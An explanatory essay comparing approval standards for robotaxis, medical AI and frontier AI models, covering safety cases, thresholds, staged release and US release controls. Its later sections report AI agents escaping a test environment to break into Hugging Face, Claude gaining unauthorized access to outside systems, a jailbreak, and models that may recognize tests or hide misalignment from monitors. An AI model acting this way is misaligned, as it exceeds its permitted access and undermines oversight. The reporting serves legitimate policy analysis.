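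Many crashes are less clear-cut. In January 2026 a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said its car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. Koopman writes in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that NHTSA is also examining whether the car was cautious enough near an elementary school at drop-off time. A fast reaction does not settle that question, because a careful driver might have slowed down before she appeared.

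### Patients, passengers and bystanders

A patient agrees to have a defibrillator, and a passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but a pedestrian has no say in which cars drive past. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, similarly contrasts individual risks such as eating fatty food, which people mostly choose, with societal risks such as a gas plant, which others tend to impose on them. A choice also means less when people don't know the risks. Guidant's patients did not know about the flaw in their devices, and a 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot may not understand its dangers.

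Pedestrians never agreed to human drivers either. Hansson points out that if everyone could veto the risks that others impose, nobody could drive a car or heat a house with coal. Requiring everyone's consent would rule out human drivers as well as robotaxis, so it is no reason to prefer human drivers. If robotaxis lower a pedestrian's risk, keeping them off the road also exposes her to danger without her consent.

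Bystanders can reasonably ask for a public decision by officials who answer to them, honest information about the danger, and someone to hold responsible when things go wrong. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, want developers to state the ethical principles behind their decisions on consent and acceptable risk in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. This would give bystanders something specific to challenge, though it would not amount to consent.

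Companies can also shift responsibility onto people who had little control. After Elaine Herzberg's death, the Uber car's safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charges, although investigators had found serious failings in its safety culture. Koopman and Widen borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a faulty system. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that blaming users for crashes they had no real chance of preventing is a form of defamation. They would consider having all users share the cost of crashes instead, through a tax or compulsory insurance.

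*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that a theory based on prospects, as Frick's is, cannot explain why victims deserve compensation. If a robotaxi service lowered everyone's risk, a pedestrian it injured still received the improvement in prospects that justified the service. Judged by results, though, that pedestrian was seriously injured by an activity that benefits many others. This is a good reason to use both methods. Prospects can determine whether to permit a product, and results can determine what its makers owe the people it injures.

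### When each objection defeats the argument

| Objection | It defeats the argument if | Otherwise it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The product no longer looks safer once the failure is counted, or its record does not cover the version or conditions in question | A repair, with independent testing |
| Distribution | Some group's risk rises without a fair return, and no feasible change would protect it | Separate figures for each group, and a safer design |
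| Negligence | The company knows of a danger that it could cheaply avoid, and continues anyway | Fines, damages and a narrower operating domain |
| Consent and accountability | The company hides the risk, or nobody can hold it responsible | Disclosure, a public decision and payment to victims |

An objection may defeat the argument for deploying one part of a service but not the rest. Waymo's failed repairs were a good reason to keep its cars away from school buses and off freeways, but not to ban them from city streets.

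Regulators also have to consider what people would lose from a suspension. Suspending Cruise barely reduced safety. But if a dishonest company were the only supplier of a vaccine that saved thousands of children a year, suspending it could kill far more people than its dishonesty had. In that case, officials should keep the vaccine available, take over the safety monitoring and prosecute the people responsible.

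## Approval standards for automated vehicles and medical AI

The objections to the net-safety argument are easier to handle if the approval rule accounts for them. Regulators have written several such rules for automated vehicles. Most now focus on how carefully a car drives and how well the company manages its risks, rather than on whether the car beats the average driver's crash rate. The FDA weighs a medical device's total benefit against its total harm, but it allows most medical AI software onto the market without a clinical trial.

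| Standard for vehicles | Evidence that satisfies it | Effect of one serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance (German ethics commission, 2017) | Good reason to expect less harm than from human driving | Does not rule out a license if the risk was unavoidable |
| Careful and competent driver (Britain, 2024) | Tests of driving behavior in simulation, on tracks and on roads | Officials can ask whether a careful driver would have done the same |
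| No unreasonable risk (UN and EU rules) | A safety case, tests and audits of the company | The company must investigate, report and correct its safety case |
| California's permit rules (2026) | A safety case and 50,000 test miles per phase | A notice of violation, limits on operation or suspension |

### Germany's positive risk balance

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) made the best-known official version of the net-safety argument. The transport minister appointed philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop to the commission. Its second rule allows automated driving systems to be licensed only if licensing them is expected to bring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", which the commission called a positive balance of risks.

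That wording makes lower total harm necessary for a license but not sufficient. The third rule comes closer to making it sufficient, because remaining risks do not count against automated driving if the balance is positive. But it covers only "technologically unavoidable" risks, so a company could not use a good average to excuse a fault it knew how to fix. Cruise had a software fix about a month after its car dragged a pedestrian, so it would have struggled to call that risk unavoidable.

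The commission also refused to let cars sacrifice one person to save several, but it thought that programming a car to minimize the number of victims could be acceptable if this reduced every road user's risk "in equal measure". Its reasoning resembles Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's argument about prospects, and Nida-Rümelin spoke to the commission. Taken literally, an equal reduction is too strict a requirement. Waymo's cars reduce injuries to pedestrians more than injuries to motorcyclists, but motorcyclists have no reason to object to that.

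Positive risk balance is fairly easy to justify to the public, and Kirchmair (2023) writes in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* that the commission's report paved the way for Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving. But the rule is incomplete as a test for approving a particular car, because the commission did not specify which drivers to use as the baseline, how many miles a company needs or how certain the result must be.

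### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a more demanding standard than the average driver. It also aims for roads to be safer with automated vehicles than without them, which is a positive risk balance for the whole country.

If impaired and distracted drivers covered 5 percent of miles but caused a third of crashes, everyone else would have a crash rate 30 percent below the average. A car only 10 percent safer than average, the lowest threshold in RAND's model, would then fail the more demanding British test.

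The Act requires the transport secretary to set out the details in a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport published a draft in June 2026 in its consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to BIBA (2026), an insurance brokers' association, the consultation was due to close on September 9, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027.

The department had good reasons for rejecting a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results, local crash data are unreliable in places, and the figures would be available only after officials had authorized the cars. Britain has about five road deaths per billion vehicle miles, so by the rule of three a company would need about 600 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no deadlier than average.

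The draft has ten principles for how cars should behave, including obeying temporary restrictions such as roadworks, anticipating hazards, responding to emergency services and staying within the conditions a car was designed for. Officials can test much of this before launch. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering holding one type of system to an even higher standard, that of a driver good enough to enter training as an examiner.

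The department expects cars that drive like careful drivers to make the roads safer overall. That is likely but not certain, because software can drive well in every ordinary test and still lack knowledge that an examiner assumes any person has. No driving test checks, for example, whether a candidate would drive on with someone trapped under the car. The Act therefore also requires the transport secretary to monitor the cars and report on their safety every year.

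The British approach is better than crash statistics for judging a failure after it happens. Driving into a closed work zone counts against the car even if nobody is hurt, while a crash that no careful driver could have avoided need not. *Automated vehicles* suggests that officials could use the principles this way when deciding on sanctions.

The draft is weaker on risk transfer. The department writes that safer roads should not come at the expense of any group of road users, but the principle itself only calls for companies to avoid a "disproportionate" increase in any group's risk. That wording could permit a small increase in pedestrians' risk in return for a large benefit to passengers, and the final version should specify whether such a trade is allowed.

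In an earlier consultation, 56 percent of respondents favored the standard and 39 percent opposed it. Participants in six public workshops found the phrase "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous, and were more willing to accept it once they understood that it meant better than average. The ambiguity also means that companies cannot be sure in advance how a minister will interpret the phrase.

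### Unreasonable risk and the safety case

Engineers usually define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Under the main car-industry standard, a risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts" (quoted in Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025, *Toward a Harmonized Approach*). This definition rightly treats acceptable risk as a moral question, but it gives engineers nothing to measure.

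*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) examines a UN regulation on cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and a 2022 EU regulation on fully automated cars. Under both regulations, risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than in a car driven by a competent and careful person. The UN regulation also focuses on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable, so it allows for some collisions.

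In June 2026 a UN forum approved broader rules for fully automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations of their kind. The rules have two versions, under separate treaties. One is for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on July 30 that this version will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. The other is a global technical regulation, and each country, including the United States, can decide whether to put it into its own law.

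The new rules rely mainly on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft technical regulation, notes that the draft contains no numerical safety threshold. A company has to define the operating domain (the roads and conditions in which the car may drive), identify the hazards there and present evidence that it has controlled them. It also needs independent audits, a data recorder in each car and a system for reporting safety problems after launch.

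Suppose a company claims that its cars will not enter closed work zones, and supports this with simulations of many cone arrangements, test-track trials and records from public roads. Loba and colleagues argue that it should also explain why that evidence is trustworthy, for instance by showing that simulated cones produce similar sensor readings to real ones. If a car then drives into a work zone, the claim as stated is false, and the company has to find out which part of its evidence was misleading. A crash rate gives much less guidance about what to fix.

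The main weakness is that the company writes the safety case for its own product. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) warns against collecting evidence first and building the argument around it, a bias it links to severe aviation accidents. It recommends that engineers develop the argument along with the car and keep revising it after launch. That would help, but outsiders still need enough access and expertise to find what the company left out.

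Companies also have some freedom in how they interpret the careful driver standard. In GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposes that manufacturers explain their method, which could use either a reference driver or a set of behaviors. A reference driver is a model of a human with, for example, a fixed reaction time. The Cruise car would probably pass a reference driver test for its first impact with the pedestrian, because a human could not have braked in time either. A behavior test might also cover whether the car should have slowed when the Nissan hit her in the next lane.

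### European and American federal rules

The EU generally treats UN vehicle regulations as mandatory but can amend them, according to Nolte and colleagues. If the new regulation takes effect, it will probably shape European approvals, which authorities grant before a vehicle goes on sale. American manufacturers instead certify that their own vehicles comply with federal standards. No federal standard yet covers how an automated car must drive.

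NHTSA asked for views on the UN draft in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), but Sidley expects the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. In July, the Trump administration was developing its own requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

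Congress is considering a safety case requirement too. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act in February. The bill would set federal safety standards and override state laws on automated vehicles. According to Smart Cities Dive, an earlier draft would have required manufacturers to submit a safety case to NHTSA but let them certify it themselves. In June the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) was unsure whether the responsible House committee would agree on broader legislation.

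Self-certification is cheap and quick, but it doesn't provide the independent evidence that a legitimate standard needs. A company could leave an awkward hazard out of its safety case, as Cruise left out of its federal crash reports that its car had dragged a pedestrian. If a federal law overrode state rules, California might no longer be able to demand more evidence.

### California's 2026 rules

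California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) summarizes the new rules California adopted on April 28, 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. The company must also prepare a safety case covering its hardware, software and operations.

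The mileage requirement is far too low to establish safety. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.19 in a 50,000-mile phase. Software with five times the human rate would still have a 39 percent chance of completing a phase without an injury crash. The required miles can reveal frequent mistakes, such as stopping in the wrong place, but the safety case has to provide most of the evidence about serious harm.

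The rules are stronger after launch. Companies must report miles driven, system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. Police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Instead of suspending the whole service, the DMV can limit a fleet's size, its speed, or the locations and weather in which it operates. Its November order keeping Waymo off freeways was one such restriction.

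This makes California's system the most workable of the four after a failure. Its legitimacy is less secure, because the DMV's summary does not specify the level of safety needed to get or regain a permit. A company can complete every required step without knowing how safe its vehicles must be, and pedestrians cannot find out either.

### How the FDA weighs benefit and risk

The FDA's rule for the riskiest medical devices, such as implanted defibrillators, resembles the net-safety argument. The manufacturer must show with valid scientific evidence that the probable benefits to health outweigh the probable risks when people use the device as directed. It must also show that the device produces clinically significant results in a large share of its intended patients. Reviewers consider how likely, large and lasting the benefits and harms are, how uncertain the evidence is, what alternatives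 exist and how much risk patients would accept.

For diagnostic software, most of the harm comes from wrong answers. Suppose a program reads 10,000 scans and finds five cancers that doctors would have missed, but also raises 100 additional false alarms. The program is probably worth using if a false alarm leads to a second scan, but it may not be if a false alarm leads to risky surgery. The same error rates can therefore justify approval for one use but not for another.

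Most AI devices avoid this full assessment by taking an easier route called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, which usually means that it has the same purpose and is at least as safe and effective. Manufacturers often do this with stored scans or laboratory tests, which is quick and fairly cheap. But because the device is compared with another product, the comparison may never establish whether patients are better off with either.

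Software also changes after approval. Normally a manufacturer needs new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what could go wrong.

A company whose software detects strokes might plan to retrain it for new brands of scanner. It could promise to release an update only if the software still finds at least 95 percent of strokes in a set of scans not used in training. If the update passes, the company can release it without returning to the FDA. Adding tumor detection would require a new review. Car regulators could use the same method to decide which updates require fresh testing and which can rely on miles driven before the update.

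### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) covers 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by late 2024. Sixty of them, about 6 percent, had been recalled, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common problems were errors in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The vast majority of the recalled devices had not gone through a clinical trial.

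This does not prove that trials would have prevented the recalls, because few AI devices of any kind have been through a trial. *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 authorized devices, and randomized trials for only 22. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices in the recall study but accounted for more than 90 percent of the recalls, perhaps partly because more hospitals use their products and notice the faults.

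A recall may also require only a software correction, and many patients may have benefited from the device in the meantime. The early timing is still concerning, because a short trial in a few hospitals might have found some of the problems that appear within months of ordinary use. No trial of normal size would have caught the rare defect in Guidant's defibrillators, but frequent measurement errors are much easier to detect.

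### Mammograms in Sweden

Testing AI in ordinary care can produce strong evidence. In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other, AI scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores.

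Gommers and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and that AI did not increase false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12 percent less common in the AI group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In earlier results from the trial, AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent.

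The percentages come from 338 of 420 cancers found with AI and 262 of 355 found without it. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Most of the additional cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some women may have been treated for cancers that would never have harmed them. The trial has not yet shown a reduction in deaths.

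The new method also changes who is at risk of a missed cancer. A woman whose tumor the software rates as low risk loses the second radiologist who might have spotted it. Nobody can identify these women beforehand, and each woman's overall chance of detection appears to rise, so the change is easier to justify than shifting risk onto a known group. Hospitals should still check whether the software misses particular types of tumor or works less well for some women.

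This evidence meets both tests for a standard more fully than most of the driving rules do. The researchers compared AI with the care women would otherwise have received, and they measured cancers rather than agreement with a doctor. The evidence supports using AI to help radiologists, who still read every mammogram, but not letting software read mammograms alone.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

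In October 2026, Utah began piloting a faster way to reduce doctors' involvement, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, from Becker's Hospital Review (2026), describes three stages.

| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterward |
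| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

The AI can prescribe only a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. This limits the harm from a mistake, which matters because the first two stages cannot detect rare errors. If physicians find no serious error in 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be about 3 percent, and after 500 it could still be 0.6 percent. That rate may be tolerable for a cream that irritates the skin, but not for isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects.

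The reviews also measure whether a physician agrees with the AI, which is weaker evidence than whether patients' skin improves or how many have side effects. A comparison group of patients who saw a doctor would help to assess those outcomes. The 100- and 500-patient thresholds, like California's 50,000 miles, measure experience, and reaching them proves little unless the prescriptions were good. Utah should loosen supervision only if the error rate is below a limit set in advance, and return to full review if the rate later exceeds it.

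## Approval standards for general-purpose AI

A mammography program does one job, and researchers can compare it with the radiologists it assists. The general-purpose models behind ChatGPT and Claude write software, answer medical questions, look for security holes and do thousands of other tasks. Laws in the European Union, California and New York mostly require developers of the most capable models to assess their own models' risks and report them. In 2026 the US government went further and began controlling individual releases under a framework it has not published.

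### Why the robotaxi comparison transfers poorly

Waymo can compare itself with human drivers because a mile of city driving is a reasonable unit of exposure. A conversation with a general-purpose model is a poor unit because a request for a recipe and a request to find a flaw in a power company's software each count as one conversation, though almost all the potential for harm is in the second. An average over both would be a poor measure of that harm.

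The baseline is just as unclear. Without the model, a user might turn to a search engine, a colleague, last year's model or a competitor's, and each comparison gives a different net benefit. The same problem arose with chatbots used by people in distress.

The product also keeps changing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that companies other than the developer can retrain a model on new data or build it into software that lets it take actions, and either change can make it more dangerous. This makes it hard to decide when a new product needs a new test.

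The worst possible harms, such as an engineered epidemic, have never happened, so they don't appear in any safety record. Testers can invent scenarios, but these tend to resemble the past. For example, Carpenter and Ezell note that the stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose that everyday use of a model saves about 1,000 lives a year, with a likely range of 900 to 1,100 based on good studies. Releasing the model also adds a small yearly chance of a catastrophe that would kill ten million people. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths equal the lives saved. Analysts think the chance is probably far lower, but they aren't sure.

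| Yearly chance of catastrophe | Analysts' confidence in it | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 in 500 | 10% | 20,000 |
| Weighted average (about 1 in 5,000) | | 2,009 |

On these numbers, the release adds about 1,000 deaths a year on average, even though the analysts are 90 percent confident that it saves nearly 1,000 lives a year. Measuring the everyday benefit more precisely would not change that result.

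Waiting for experience would barely change it either. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 500 a year, there is still a 98 percent chance of ten years without one, so ten quiet years should lower the analysts' confidence in the worse figure only from 10 percent to 9.8 percent. By the rule of three, showing that the risk was below the break-even point would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

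This calculation is weak because it depends on a number nobody can measure. Release becomes worthwhile if the analysts' confidence in the worse figure is below about 5 percent, but it is hard to see how anyone could reliably tell 3 percent from 10. A critic could also block any product by imagining a large enough disaster. Carpenter and Ezell warn against this, and say a regulator should also consider how people would respond to the danger. Withholding a model also carries risks, for instance if the model would have helped scientists stop an epidemic.

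Safeguards are often a better response than a ban. If they cut the chance of catastrophe by 90 percent, expected deaths fall to about 200 a year, and releasing the model is worthwhile as long as the safeguards preserve most of its benefits. The practical problem is finding out whether the safeguards work. Five designs for an approval standard address this problem in different ways.

| Design | Who decides | Evidence | What a failure triggers |
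|---|---|---|---|
| License before release | Regulator | Tests the regulator requires and observes | Refusal or removal from the market |
| Safety case | Company, subject to outside review | A structured argument with supporting tests | A corrected argument or restrictions on the model |
| Fixed risk threshold | Whoever sets the threshold in advance | Tests of dangerous abilities | Stronger safeguards or a halt |
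| Marginal-risk test | Usually the company | Comparison with tools people already have | Delay or more safeguards |
| Staged release | Company, sometimes with the government | Incidents among early users | Narrower access or a return to an earlier version |

### Licensing on the model of drug approval

Drug regulators require a company to test its product, then use the results to decide whether the company may sell it. Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation and argue that the two powers reinforce each other, because a company has a strong reason to test properly if it cannot sell the product until it does. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) adds that rich technology firms often treat fines as a business expense, which they could not do with a refusal of approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) favors working toward approval regulation for frontier AI, meaning the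 most capable general-purpose models.

Drugs suit approval regulation unusually well. A drug is a fixed molecule with a known sponsor, and its trials are hard to hide. Regulators also know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and many of these occur often enough in trials to be analyzed statistically. Frontier models lack most of these features. A regulator might approve a model and never see the modified versions, or watch every test and still miss the dangerous behavior. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk perhaps the most important obstacle. Even the FDA has trouble enforcing tests after approval. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 five years later.

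Carpenter and Ezell reply that drug approval took most of a century to develop. The 1906 law let the US government act only after a drug was on sale. The government began requiring review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. AI regulators could likewise begin with registration and reporting, and could detect large training runs through the data centers that host them. This is a good answer for ordinary harms, but Carpenter and Ezell concede that it is weaker for catastrophes. Crises helped bring about the major drug laws, and a severe enough AI disaster might leave no chance to learn from it.

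### American release controls in 2026

The United States acquired something like a licensing system within a few months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and in June, President Trump issued an executive order on frontier models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) explains that the order told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) argues that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but that participation should have been compulsory.

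On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from everyone. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently prompted the controls, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The models returned on July 1. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement de facto licensing.

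OpenAI soon faced similar limits. On June 26, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could regard such a request as truly voluntary.

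These events show that a government can stop a release within days, which matters if a model is dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the government did not act on a standard that it had set in advance and justified publicly. The administration reportedly finalized its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, had complained in July that nobody knew what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The government was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over defense work, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real reason.

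The James Madison Institute objects to any such choke point because each administration would inherit a political tool. It prefers voluntary testing by a Commerce Department center that already evaluates models before release. The fear is reasonable, but the events of June show that a government can create a choke point without a licensing law. A law could at least require published criteria, written reasons and an expiry date. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) would add free-speech protections. According to an analysis in Just Security, the executive order could not have created mandatory licensing without statutory authority.

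### Safety cases and METR's review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a safety case for general-purpose models. Its section on misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend, rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably contain the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. The report also lists ways it could be wrong, for instance if models recognize tests more often than Anthropic thinks. It also covers models that the company uses only internally, which a license for public release would not.

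Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training were good. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

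The review shows that outsiders can check whether a conclusion follows from the evidence, and whether the public version of a report makes that evidence look better than it is. The reviewers could not check the evidence itself, because they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing. If a company can veto reviews, the published ones may be more favorable than the rest. The conclusion is also temporary, because an argument based on limited abilities weakens as models become more capable.

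Giving an outside reviewer more access does not necessarily let the public check more. Anthropic shared extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk.

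Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing safety cases is premature. Engineers know how to measure whether a car brakes in time, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and training may simply teach models to do well on the tests. The best reply is that a written safety case lets outsiders find the weakest step in its argument, as METR did. So for now, safety cases are more useful for exposing bad arguments than for certifying that a model is safe.

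The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives this approach some legal weight. Signing is voluntary, but it is one way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. By the time a signatory puts such a model on the market, it must send regulators a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, but it does not have to wait for their approval. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order that a model be restricted or withdrawn.

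### Fixed thresholds

A threshold is a level of danger, set in advance, that commits the developer to a response if a model reaches it. The simplest thresholds are based on the number of computing operations used in training. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's frontier AI law applies above 10^26. These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure computation rather than danger, so they are useful mainly for deciding which models need closer attention.

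Company frameworks also set thresholds for abilities, such as helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. California requires large developers to publish their thresholds and follow their own frameworks, but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. New York's original bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped the ban, and the law, which takes effect in January 2027, is much closer to California's.

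The main technical difficulty is that it is much easier for a test to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR thought the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities from the tests alone.

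Companies can also rewrite their thresholds. Anthropic's August report describes changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy abandoned the company's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that risks were under control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility.

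Some flexibility is sensible, because early thresholds may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company that can move a threshold as its models approach it has not really committed to anything. A regulator could fix much of this problem by requiring outside approval for changes, and by treating a model as over the threshold whenever tests cannot show it is below. The second rule would cover some harmless models, so crossing a threshold should lead to stronger safeguards and closer review before a ban.

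### Marginal-risk tests

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. OpenAI's 2025 framework uses this idea to allow the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. This makes sense because withholding information that is available in any library does not make anyone safer.

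Researchers can apply the test by giving one group of volunteers the model and another only the internet, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. The result is much more informative than a list of the model's alarming answers, but it is specific to those volunteers and that task. An expert with more time might benefit in ways that a beginner would not.

The more serious problem is that the baseline rises with every release. If ten models in a row each add 5 percent to the risk left by the one before, each looks almost harmless, but together they raise the risk by 63 percent. Each company can also defend its model by pointing to its competitors' models. Regulators could keep small increases from adding up to a large one by fixing the baseline at a past date and limiting the total increase since then, though this test would be stricter than companies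 would like.

### Staged release and incident reports

In a staged release, a company gives a model to a few users, watches for problems and then widens access, much as Utah's prescription pilot gradually reduces doctors' checks. This design suits frequent updates best because each new version can go through the same stages. If something goes wrong, the company can switch users back to the previous version.

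Early stages catch common faults but are poor at catching rare malicious users. If one user in ten million would try to make a weapon, a preview for 10,000 randomly chosen people would have only a 0.1 percent chance of including such a person, and a preview for vetted partners would have an even smaller chance. Rollback also fails once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that the developer then loses control of the model. A good staged system would therefore test for dangerous abilities before the first stage and publish the weights last, if at all.

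It also needs reliable incident reports, which depend on companies looking for incidents. After OpenAI disclosed a serious security failure in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own models' tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outsiders' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth case, from January, which the company found in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. In all four cases, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

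Legal deadlines for reporting an incident start only when the company discovers it. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours, and the EU code gives signatories five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. In California, a loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. A model that broke into a company and hurt nobody might not qualify, even though such near misses are the best warning a regulator is likely to get.

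### The response to the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, published technical and independent reports, and strengthened its safeguards. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic later reported slowing part of their training to improve safety.

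California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

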